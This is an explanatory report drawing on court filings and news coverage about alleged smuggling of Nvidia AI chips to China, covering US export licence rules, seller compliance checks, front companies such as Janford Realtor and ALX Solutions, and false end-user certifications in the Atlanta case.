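# How AI chip smugglers hid their shipments, according to court filings

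## What the export rules require and which court cases are compared

AI chip smuggling is the unlicensed export of advanced computing chips to buyers in countries that the United States restricts, above all China. Prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have brought criminal cases over the trade since early 2025. Their filings describe, sometimes message by message, how people bought, disguised and moved the hardware, nearly all of which contains chips designed by the American company Nvidia.

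The goods in these cases are AI accelerators and the servers that contain them. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The accelerators here are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300, listed from oldest to newest. An AI server is a computer that holds several accelerators, often eight. Most of the chips changed hands inside servers, which made them harder to hide, because a server is heavy and carries a serial number, and the company that sold it can send someone to check that it is still where it should be.

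### Which chips need a licence

The licence requirement dates from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports, released its first rule on advanced chips. The rule covered both the chips and computers containing them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which followed a year later, so an accelerator is still controlled when it is inside a server. BIS's stated concerns were China's "military modernization", including nuclear weapons development, and intelligence gathering and surveillance, as quoted in Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

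BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, a little over the 4,800 at which the strictest control on data-centre chips begins. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800, and the B200 has about 36,000.

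Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, which made applying nearly pointless. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, but the B200 and B300 are not, so applications for them still face the presumption of denial. To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait for their chips and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. The Chinese customer must also screen its users, including remote users, and an independent American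 laboratory must test a sample before any chips leave the country.

As of December 2026, all five chips still need a licence for China, but applicants have a real prospect of getting one for the H200 and weaker models. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), citing the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that the US approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Deliveries were much slower. In mid-July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries for the Chinese internet companies ByteDance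 and Tencent.

The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports, meaning shipments of US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another, and to sales to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere in the world. An H200 in a Malaysian warehouse is therefore no easier to send lawfully to China than it was in 2025. The new policy also doesn't help sellers who never applied for a license.

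For most of the period in these cases, the rules still allowed the sale of servers to genuine local users in much of Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that, according to prosecutors in a Los Angeles case, exports to Malaysia and Singapore required no licence at the time of the shipments. Whether a sale was allowed therefore depended on whether the declared end user, the person or company that would actually use the goods, was real. Since 19 November 2026, a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) has required licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries, unless the user has its headquarters in the United States. Even for chips that never go to China, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows they will serve Chinese companies from a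 foreign data centre and the computing power offered to those companies exceeds a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s.

### The checks on an order

A server bought for a hidden Chinese customer has to get past several people before it arrives, and sometimes past others afterwards.

The manufacturer or reseller checks the order first, and is supposed to find out who the customer is, who is behind it and whether it has any plausible use for the machines. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal commentary, advises exporters to trace a customer's ultimate owners, because the licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they take delivery. In the Atlanta case, prosecutors allege that one seller's compliance controls stopped a $170 million order.

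The seller will usually also want an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods and where. It gives the seller specific claims to verify, and a written record of them if they turn out to be false. A signed statement doesn't by itself prove that the claims are true.

Before the goods leave, the exporter or its agent files an export declaration through a government computer system. The declaration describes and classifies the goods, states their value, names the destination and the consignee (the recipient named in the shipping papers), and cites a licence or a reason for not needing one. Customs officers can then check the cargo against the declaration and detain shipments. They cannot open every box, and a dull description, like those alleged in the Houston filings, gives them little reason to pick one pallet over another.

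The consignee takes delivery when the shipment lands. It is often a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport and has no use of its own for an AI server. Sending the goods on to China is a re-export, which requires a US licence even though the goods are already abroad. A consignee that noticed a change of destination could stop the diversion at this point, unless it was complicit and was providing a respectable address for the shipment.

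The last two checks come after delivery and, unlike most of the earlier ones, are done in person. The seller may audit the customer, counting servers and comparing serial numbers with its sales records. EconoTimes reports that in the New York case, the compliance team at Supermicro (formally Super Micro Computer), a Californian server maker, recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the machines on show were dummies. The Commerce Department can also carry out a post-shipment verification, in which US officials visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Deceiving those officials can be a crime separate from the export.

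### The cases

The American prosecutions began with small resellers and now include a co-founder of a major manufacturer. An early case opened in Los Angeles in August 2025, when the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares four later cases, from Tampa, Houston, New York and Los Angeles. As of late November 2026, Dennis lists the Los Angeles prosecution of Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, as the newest. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) made that case public on 1 October. The table adds the Atlanta case and the prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore. It gives the date of the latest reported step for each case, since some have probably moved on.

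| Defendants and court | First charges | Hardware and alleged period | Alleged value | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | Complaint, August 2025 | AI accelerators, October 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges pending, August 2025 |
| Ho, Li and others, Janford Realtor (Tampa) | Indictment, November 2025 | 400 A100s, October 2024 to January 2025; agents stopped two further loads, of H100 systems and H200s | $3.89 million in payments from China | Government seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s, May 2026 |
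| Hsu and his company Hao Global; Gong; Yuan (Houston) | Hsu's case unsealed and complaints against Gong and Yuan announced, December 2025 | H100s and H200s, October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Hsu and Hao Global: guilty pleas, October 2025, with Hsu's sentencing set for February 2026. Gong and Yuan: in custody, December 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (New York) | Indictment, unsealed March 2026 | Servers with H200s and B200s; the largest dated batch runs from late April to mid-May 2025 | $2.5 billion in sales to one buyer, with over $510 million diverted in those weeks | Sun: guilty plea, sentencing set for September 2027. Liaw: not guilty plea, due in court May 2027. Chang: at large. All as of December 2026 |
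| Zheng, Kelly and English (Atlanta) | Complaint, March 2026 | Servers with A100s, H100s and A800s, from May 2023 | $170 million for the first order, which failed | Zheng in custody, indictment decision due by June, as of May 2026 |
| Lui, Earthmade (Los Angeles) | Indictment, announced October 2026 | Servers containing US-made GPUs | More than $300 million | Arrest, October 2026 |
| Nine defendants (Keelung, Taiwan) | Indictment, August 2026 | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China | Counted in servers | Charges pending, as of December 2026 |
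| Three men (Singapore) | Fraud charges, February 2025 | AI servers | — | Charges filed, February 2025 |

The amounts in the money column can't be compared directly. Dennis puts the total for four of the American cases at roughly $974 million, but notes that the individual figures measure different things. The Tampa figure is cash the defendants received, while the others are values of hardware, and the Houston one includes attempted exports that did not succeed. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) shows that the New York figure of $510 million covers only a few weeks in spring 2025, so it is better read as a minimum than as the size of the scheme. The $2.5 billion figure can't replace it, because it counts everything sold to the buyer, whether or not it was delivered to China.

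Some of the dates conflict too. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Sun pleaded guilty before a judge on 8 October 2026 and that Liaw's trial was moved from November to March 2027. Five weeks later, EconoTimes cites a plea agreement of 12 November and says Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. The later report is more likely to be current on Liaw, although it does not call the May date a trial. EconoTimes also lists "judgments" among the outcomes in the American cases without naming the defendants. Hsu, whose sentencing was scheduled for February 2026, may well be one of them.

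Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the New York case.

### What each kind of filing can establish

Most of what the public knows about these schemes comes from the government's side. A complaint is an investigator's sworn accusation. A judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime, and the defence normally has no say at that point. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the Houston cases, says at the end that a complaint "is merely an allegation". Complaints can still contain good evidence. The one in the Atlanta case reproduces screenshots of the defendants' own messages, which are stronger evidence than an agent's summary of them, even if the agent chose which messages to quote.

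An indictment sets out the formal charges a defendant has to answer. In the United States, a grand jury, a panel of citizens, approves it after hearing the prosecutor's evidence but not the defence's case, and needs to find only probable cause. In Taiwan, prosecutors issue the indictment themselves. The choice of offence affects both the possible sentence and what prosecutors must prove. In Houston, Benlin Yuan faces up to 20 years on a charge of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the licence rules. Fanyue Gong, whose workers allegedly relabelled the chips, faces up to 10 on a charge of conspiring to smuggle goods. In Singapore the charge is fraud, so prosecutors have to prove that suppliers were lied to, but need not prove a breach of American export law.

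A guilty plea is much stronger evidence than an accusation, because the defendant admits the offence and the judge has to find facts that support the admission. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, which Patel lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, plus obstruction of justice. The plea establishes the core of the scheme against Sun, but it covers only the facts Sun accepted, not every detail in the indictment, and it does not convict Liaw. Sun has also agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. A jury may find that testimony persuasive, though Liaw's lawyers will surely point out that Sun is awaiting sentence. Similarly, Hsu's plea in the Houston case does not prove the accusations against Gong and Yuan.

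This report therefore calls most of the conduct in the table "alleged" and uses "admitted" for what Hsu, Hao Global and Sun accepted in their pleas. It does not call any of the conduct "proved" because that would require a conviction at trial, and no published account of these cases reports one.

EconoTimes mentions "one decision excluding key evidence" in the five American cases it reviews, but names neither the case nor the evidence. Its total of 14 defendants fits the Tampa, Houston, New York, Atlanta and Earthmade cases combined, which would probably rule out ALX, but the total doesn't show which of the five cases had the ruling. Prosecutors cannot put excluded evidence before a jury. Judges commonly exclude evidence because investigators obtained it improperly or because it breaks a rule about what jurors may hear. The events may still have happened, and other evidence can still support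 the charges. Until the ruling is identified, an allegation in any of these five cases that rests on a single recording or a single phone deserves more caution than one also supported by bank records and shipping papers.

### Five questions about sophistication

Prosecutors often use the word "sophisticated". When US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei announced the Houston cases, he described a "sophisticated smuggling network". Dennis also quotes him calling Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Both descriptions might be right, since an elaborate network can include a company that is little more than a name. But five more specific questions are more useful for comparing schemes than whether they were "sophisticated".

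1. How many separate checks did the scheme defeat? The word "separate" matters here. If a seller accepts a false end-user statement, copies the name into the export declaration and customs waves the shipment through, three checks have failed and somebody has told one lie. Fooling an auditor who turns up later to count machines is a different sort of achievement, because a new person is looking at new evidence.

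2. Did the deception go beyond paper? Typing a false description costs almost nothing. Relabelling chips, as the Houston complaint alleges, or building a room of dummy servers, as the New York indictment does, takes workers, premises and materials. It also leaves more for investigators to find.

3. Did insiders help? An employee of the seller knows what the compliance team will ask and may be able to vouch for the customer in person. This makes a scheme more dangerous. It does not necessarily make it cleverer, since the insider may be getting by on trust where an outsider would have needed a convincing forgery.

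4. What did the people involved do when somebody became suspicious? They might stop, change the story or carry on as before. Yuan allegedly discussed what to tell US authorities after they detained a shipment. Stanley Yi Zheng, in the Atlanta case, allegedly told a partner to delete every mention of China from a sales pitch, in a chat that prosecutors now have.

5. How long did the scheme last, and which mistakes exposed it? Duration is the easiest of these to misread. The ALX case alleges almost three years of exports worth tens of millions of dollars, and the New York case alleges more than $510 million in a matter of weeks. A scheme may survive because it is well hidden or because nobody is looking, and the start date in a charging document reflects what prosecutors think they can prove. The cause of exposure says more, where the filings give it. Often they do not, since investigators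 have their own reasons for keeping quiet about what first caught their attention.

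## Front buyers in company and bank records

A front buyer is a company that buys in its own name for a hidden customer. If a data-centre operator in China ordered H100s from an American distributor, the distributor would have to refuse or apply for a licence. But an order from a small company in Florida looks like a domestic sale, which is not an export. The front then takes delivery, becomes the exporter and fills in the shipping papers. By then the distributor has been paid and has no particular reason to ask where the machines went.

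Some fronts tell the seller that the goods are going abroad and pose as resellers. They then have to name a foreign customer, whom the seller can check, but that customer is not the one paying.

Setting up such a company is cheap. Most American states require a form and a fee, and officials don't visit to check that the business does what its name suggests. The money is much harder to disguise. A new company with two or three people behind it can rarely afford hundreds of accelerators, so the real customer has to send at least part of the price in advance from a Chinese account to an American one. The sending and receiving banks each keep a record of the wire transfer, with the names of both parties, the date and the amount, and the people running the front can't delete these records as they can their chats.

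Investigators can then compare the bank records with the export records to see whether the payer and the consignee differ. A mismatch alone is weak evidence, because parent companies pay for their subsidiaries' equipment, and a freight forwarder named as consignee would not normally pay for goods it only transports. The mismatch is more suspicious when the payer is in a country the exporter never mentioned and nobody connected with the declared destination has paid anything.

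Several of the American cases involve a front. In Houston, Hao Global and its owner Hsu received more than $50 million in wires that originated in China, according to the Justice Department. The New York case centers on a far larger buyer that prosecutors call Company-1. Janford Realtor in Tampa and ALX Solutions in Los Angeles were much smaller, and their payments are easier to follow. All of the conduct in the Tampa and Los Angeles cases is alleged.

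### Janford Realtor

Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond face charges in Tampa. Ho and Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, LLC, which never took part in any property deals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Ho was the company's registered agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf, and Li was listed as a manager, according to the indictment as reported in Peters's *Feds charge four with illegally smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China*. The alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

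Prosecutors allege a brokerage in which Ho, Li and Chen found buyers inside China, who placed their orders through Janford, while Raymond obtained chips through a company in Alabama (Hurtado, Eastland and Herszenhorn, *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China*). The conspirators paid one another commissions, or "kickbacks", on the sales, according to Brodkin (2025) in *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that the men also placed orders through a second American company, possibly another front, which the indictment does not name.

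The indictment describes Raymond as chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. It calls the business only "U.S. Company 1", but Raymond's LinkedIn profile names it as Bitworks. Raymond was also about to join Corvex, an AI cloud company in Virginia, as chief technology officer. Corvex withdrew the offer after the arrests and said it had played no part in the alleged scheme.

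If the allegations are right, Raymond knew where the chips were going, so Janford's front could only have helped deceive the firms that supplied Raymond, any other vendor that sold to Janford, and the US authorities. John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's National Security Division, said the defendants had used false paperwork and fake contracts to mislead the authorities, and Peters also lists fake shipping letters. An exporter can use a contract with an invented customer to explain to officials why goods are leaving the country, but the contract doesn't explain where the money came from.

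#### The four exports

The indictment lists four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. The third involved ten "supercomputers", probably AI servers, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and fitted with H100s. The fourth involved 50 separate H200s. Law enforcement disrupted the last two exports before the goods reached China.

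At a hearing for Li in Oakland, the prosecutor Noah Stern told the judge that the chips were Nvidia's most advanced at the time of export. That is hard to reconcile with the A100s, the only chips in the case that allegedly arrived, because they were already well behind Nvidia's newest products by late 2024. The A100s have a combined total processing performance of about two million, roughly the same as 126 H100s. If each HPE machine held eight H100s, which is common but not confirmed in the published accounts, the two stopped shipments would have added the equivalent of another 130 H100s. On that assumption, agents stopped about half of the computing power that Janford tried to send.

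Ho faces four counts of violating the Export Control Reform Act, which matches the number of alleged exports. Raymond faces two, and Li and Chen face one each, so prosecutors do not seem to claim that everyone took part in every shipment.

#### The wires

The conspirators allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China. Brodkin reports that the indictment lists nine wire transfers, ranging from $237,248 to $1,150,000, from two Chinese companies to Janford and to Raymond's company, the Alabama supplier. Janford also paid Raymond's company nearly $2 million, according to Peters. Chinese money therefore allegedly reached Raymond both through Janford and directly. The direct payments would weaken any defence that Raymond thought this was a domestic sale to a Florida company, although a supplier could say that its customer had arranged for someone else to pay.

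The $3.89 million was mostly the customers' money for buying chips, since the U.S. Department of Justice says the wires were to "fund this unlawful scheme". The men's profit would be whatever was left after paying for the hardware and shipping, and it may have been modest. Some coverage treats the full amount as their earnings. Axelbank's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, for example, says they made nearly $4 million.

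The $3.89 million that prosecutors have traced also looks too small to cover all four orders. It comes to about $9,700 a chip for the 400 A100s alone, with nothing left for the ten HPE machines or the H200s. The Chinese buyers may have paid only deposits on the later orders, or more money may have come in by some other route.

Prosecutors have also charged the transfers themselves as money laundering. Laundering usually means hiding the proceeds of a crime, but American law also covers sending money into the country to promote certain crimes, even when the money was legally obtained. The Tampa charges seem to be of the second kind, because the payments came in from the Chinese companies. Ho faces nine laundering counts, the same number as the listed wires, and Raymond faces seven. If each count corresponds to one wire, prosecutors are tying Raymond to seven of the nine payments. Each count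 carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as an export violation. The charge is convenient to bring because a bank can supply most of the evidence, but prosecutors still have to prove what the defendants intended the money for.

#### The office in Tampa

Janford claimed an address in a Tampa office building, but Axelbank reports that the address was phony. In May 2025, months after the 400 A100s had shipped, Ho allegedly tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty". No published account gives the reason. Someone may have noticed that it looked odd for a real estate company to export accelerators, although the new name still included "Realty".

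Greg Kehoe, the US Attorney in Tampa, asked what "in heaven's name" a realty company was doing sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand, and called it "a round peg in a square hole". His remarks don't quite explain how the investigation began. Agents may have started with the company's name, or they may have started with a tip or a bank report and noticed the name later.

Ho's lawyer declined to comment after the arrests, and Raymond did not answer Gerut's questions. Nvidia told Peters that "even small sales of older generation products on the secondary market" get strict scrutiny. If the indictment is accurate, 400 older-generation chips got through in two shipments despite that scrutiny.

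### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions had a much more plausible cover. It was a small company in El Monte, east of Los Angeles, and its name would suit almost any technology business. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28 when agents arrested them in August 2025, allegedly used it to export controlled chips to China from October 2022 to July 2025.

Freifeld (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, ALX was founded in 2022, shortly after the United States began to require licences for the chips. The alleged exports began in the same month as the rule, so very little time can have passed between the rule, the company's founding and its first shipment. Prosecutors clearly want readers to conclude that the founders set up ALX to evade the controls. The timing is consistent with that, but it would also be consistent with many honest resellers, because demand for AI hardware rose sharply in the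 same months. It therefore adds some support to a case that has other evidence, but would not be enough by itself.

The other evidence comes from comparing records of where shipments went with records of who paid ALX. In an affidavit (a sworn statement) supporting the complaint, a Commerce Department agent described reviewing export records, business records and company websites. The agent identified a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones that went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies had paid ALX. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

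Forwarders don't normally pay for the goods they handle, so it is unremarkable that these paid nothing. But if they were only handling the goods, a customer in Singapore or Malaysia should have paid ALX or had an explanation for why someone else did. The agent instead found payers in Hong Kong and China. A lawyer for the defendants could argue that a Chinese company was equipping a data centre in Malaysia, which does happen. That would weaken the claim that the chips went to China, but it might not help much otherwise, since for much of the period the rules also required a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

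Even if the companies named in ALX's shipping records had paid for the goods, that would not have cleared ALX. In the later Earthmade case, Malaysian shippers allegedly did make payments, but prosecutors still say the goods were for China.

#### What ALX bought and how it described it

ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and told the company that the customers were in Singapore and Japan, according to Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. Those chips alone would have more than one and a half times the processing performance of Janford's 400 A100s. Supermicro is not a defendant in the case. The purchases also give investigators a third set of records to compare with the first two. ALX named Japan to its supplier, while the 21 or more shipments that the agent describes went to Singapore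 and Malaysia. ALX could have sent other shipments to Japan, so the records don't necessarily conflict, but an investigator would want to pursue the difference.

The Justice Department uses the December 2024 shipment as its example, but its description is somewhat unclear. It says ALX "falsely labeled that it was sending GPUs subject to federal laws and regulations", when the shipment contained GPUs that needed a licence for China. This most likely means that the shipping papers listed GPUs but described a kind that could be sent without a licence. If so, only the kind of GPU was misdescribed, and anyone who opened the boxes would have had to check the model to see the problem.

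The Justice Department quotes a description of "the most powerful GPU chip on the market" but does not name the model. Freifeld names H100s among the exports. Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* adds the GeForce RTX 4090, a card that Nvidia sells mainly for gaming. Prosecutors put the total at tens of millions of dollars, so the $1 million payment accounts for only a small part of the alleged trade.

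#### The phones

About a week before the Justice Department announced the case, agents searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones. The government says the phones contained messages between Geng and Yang about sending export-controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law.

If the messages say that, they fill the two largest gaps in the financial evidence. Bank records can show that a Chinese company paid, but not whether the chips went to China or whether the sellers knew they needed a licence. Knowledge matters because the complaint accuses Geng and Yang of acting "knowingly and willfully", and an exporter who misread the rules would have a real defence to that. But the Justice Department only summarises the messages and calls them "incriminating", so they are harder for an outsider to assess than the screenshots in the Atlanta complaint.

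Neither defendant entered a plea at their first hearing, on 4 August 2025. The judge ordered Geng's release on a $250,000 bond and set a detention hearing for Yang. The only charge the Justice Department announced is a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. The Chinese payments therefore serve as evidence of who the customers were, rather than as separate offences as in the Tampa case.

### What a routine check would have shown

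A seller that looked up these companies' owners would have learned almost nothing, because neither front is alleged to have had a Chinese parent company. Ho is a US citizen living in Tampa, and Li and both ALX defendants lived in California. Li is a Chinese national, but that does not make a Florida company Chinese-headquartered, and a seller that rejected customers on nationality alone would treat many innocent people as suspects.

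Asking what the company did would have worked much better, at least for Janford. A search for its property listings or a visit to its office would have raised the question Kehoe asked later. But the seller is normally the first to check an order, and Janford's best-documented supplier was allegedly in on the scheme. ALX would probably have passed, because reselling computer hardware is a normal business for a small company near Los Angeles, and new companies were not unusual in 2023. The addresses in Singapore and Malaysia that received its shipments were easier to catch. The agent used company websites in the review, so anyone who looked up the recipients could have seen that they were freight companies.

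The payer's identity was the most revealing fact in both cases and also the hardest for a seller to see. When Supermicro sold to ALX, it would ordinarily have received money from ALX, a Californian customer, and could not see the Hong Kong and Chinese companies behind it. ALX's bank could see those companies but had no reason to know what a freight forwarder in Malaysia was receiving. Customs had the forwarder's name but not the bank statements. Each set of records looked more or less ordinary, and the mismatch appeared only when an investigator with legal powers combined them. Raymond's company is the exception, because it allegedly received some of the Chinese wires itself.

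Janford's name, which looked absurd on a shipping form, may have been fairly good cover at the bank. Foreign buyers do send large sums to American property companies, so a wire for $1,150,000 from China could have looked more natural in a realtor's account than in a two-man electronics exporter's. Nobody has alleged that Ho and Li chose the name for this reason, and they may have just used a company they already had.

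The two fronts were about equally simple, and their success depended on who happened to be looking. ALX allegedly made at least 21 shipments, compared with two completed shipments for Janford. ALX's blander name and more plausible business may have helped, but it also started a year earlier, and the filings do not show how much each factor mattered.

### What the records leave out about the final users

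Neither set of records identifies who ended up using the chips. The Tampa indictment refers to two Chinese companies that sent money. They could be the users, but they could equally be brokers who resold the chips. The same is true of the payers in Hong Kong and China in the ALX case. Any of these companies could also be a front for the actual user.

The published evidence in the Tampa case leaves open the possibility that a university or a start-up bought the 400 A100s, though reports on the case can give the impression that prosecutors know more. Gerut writes that, according to the indictment, China's military sought the chips for weapons design. The passage that Brodkin quotes is broader, describing China's plan to build very large supercomputers and the military and surveillance uses of those "capabilities". It explains why the United States controls the chips, but does not trace these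 400 to a weapons laboratory.

The closest thing to a link with the Chinese state is a boast by Li. Stern, a prosecutor, told the court in Oakland that Li had claimed in text messages that Li's father "had engaged in similar business on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party" and had ways to import the chips despite the controls. Brodkin takes this from *Wired*'s report of the hearing. Li may have exaggerated to make a sale, and Stern selected the messages for a judge who was deciding whether to keep Li in custody. If the claim is true, it would suggest that Li had a family route into an existing trade, but it would not show who received the A100s.

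To trace the money further, investigators would need records from the Chinese companies that sent it, and an American subpoena has much less force against those companies than against a bank in Tampa or Los Angeles.

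## False end-user statements in purchase paperwork

According to prosecutors, the orders in the Atlanta case were openly for export, so the seller wanted signed statements about where the servers were going and who would use them. They allege that Tommy Shad English signed false statements for two Thai companies, about six months apart, as part of a plan to send servers to China. They say neither order went through.

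### What the customer signs

The two documents in the Atlanta case covered the servers' destination and their end user. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English certified in the first, an "Advanced Computing Certification", that the servers were not bound for China or any other country with heightened export requirements. The second, an "End User Certification", named a Thai company as the user. A seller needs to know both because the licence rules also cover Chinese-headquartered users outside China.

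Sellers can write their own forms, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests what to include. The customer should give its address, website and line of business, and say whether it will use, stock or resell the goods. If it is not the end user, it should name the company that is. It should also say where the machines will be installed and where the customer and the end user, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered. The customer should promise to follow US export rules and pass them on to its own buyers. Someone at the customer should sign and date the form and give their job title, phone number and email address.

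The signer therefore makes the statement on the customer's behalf, and the customer may only be repeating what someone else said. English, who ran a distributor in Georgia, signed while "purporting to act on behalf of" the Thai companies, according to the Department of Justice. Published accounts do not name the two companies or indicate whether anyone at either knew about the orders.

BIS expects the seller to check the form for errors and omissions, such as a phone number from the wrong country. It also advises sellers to get a copy of a new customer's business licence and to look up when the company was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. The data centre should state in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the machines. BIS describes a site visit or a check by independent auditors as a best practice.

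Most of this is advice, but the export regulations bar anyone from going ahead with a sale with "knowledge" of a violation, which they define broadly enough to include awareness of a high probability of one. Exporters also may not "self-blind", or try to avoid a licence requirement by taking care not to find things out. A signed form therefore gives little protection to a seller with good reason to disbelieve it.

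### The warning signs on BIS's list

BIS issued this guidance in May 2025, more than a year after both Atlanta orders, so it is not a fair standard for judging what the seller did then. Older, more general "Know Your Customer" guidance already existed, and the 2025 document adds eleven warning signs specific to advanced chips.

One of them is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another is that it did but its orders rose sharply afterwards. Like ALX's founding date, these are weak signs by themselves, because many honest AI companies would match one or the other.

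Several more warning signs concern addresses. Sellers should be wary of a customer who wants a large number of chips but gives only a home address, or whose address resembles that of a company on a US restricted list. They should also be wary of an "end user" whose premises are a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. Another sign is a company that has almost no online presence, or whose website differs suspiciously between its English and other versions. BIS also lists consignees with no obvious use for large numbers of accelerators, such as freight forwarders. That description would fit the forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia that received ALX's shipments.

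One sign is a customer address in a country for which the chips need a licence. Another is that the seller cannot find out where the machines will go or where the customer's ultimate parent company is based.

The remaining two signs are about data centres. One is a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. The other is a data centre that cannot affirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the machines. This looks like the most useful sign on the list, because a seller can send somebody to check whether the building has enough power. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so if the 600 controlled servers in English's first order were of that kind, they would have needed around 6 megawatts, not counting cooling.

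### The first order

English, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong allegedly began working together in May 2023. Each ran a company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, which draws on a copy of the complaint but calls it an indictment, says Kelly's firm offered systems integration and advice to start-ups. Zheng's supposedly sold fitness electronics. English's company distributed IT equipment, so it was the obvious one of the three to order servers.

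The complaint does not name the seller, but it was probably Supermicro, because a redacted purchase order in the complaint lists what appears to be a Supermicro model number. The chipmaker is almost certainly Nvidia, whose spokesperson told CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us".

In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of the first Thai company and signed the certification about their destination. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. If each held eight, that would be 4,800 chips, twelve times as many as Janford allegedly got to China. The sale would not have needed a licence at the time if the Thai company had been the actual user.

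CRN describes a smaller purchase order, dated 29 December 2023, for 232 servers at $266,330 each, or $61,788,560 in total. It may have been a first instalment of the order for 750, though the published accounts don't explain how the two orders are related. In January 2024 English transferred more than $20 million to the seller as part payment. That is about 12% of the full order but nearly a third of the smaller one. A deposit of a third seems more plausible, so the payment gives some support to the idea of an instalment. Nobody has said publicly where the money came from.

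English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread about its upcoming compliance review. On 26 January the seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China (US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China). The seller also called it "odd" that the recipients included nobody from the Thai company, and pointed out that American companies may not sell to businesses or end users headquartered in China.

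Early in February, the chipmaker carried out its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand. The Department of Justice does not say how the chipmaker tried to do so. A company about to install $170 million of servers should be fairly easy to find, though failing to confirm a customer doesn't prove that the customer is fake. According to CRN, the seller put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment after the chipmaker's employees voiced suspicions.

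### The second order and the anonymous tip

In April 2024, English allegedly returned to the same seller on behalf of a second Thai company, asked for another 500 servers with a controlled chip, and signed the End User Certification. This deal also failed, but prosecutors do not say which check stopped it. CRN describes the order as 500 H100s, while the Department of Justice describes it as 500 servers, which could hold 4,000 chips. The prosecutors' version is safer to use.

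The seller had already objected to a China-based partner and a missing Thai customer. After that first attempt failed, the same distributor apparently responded by naming a different Thai company as the customer on the form.

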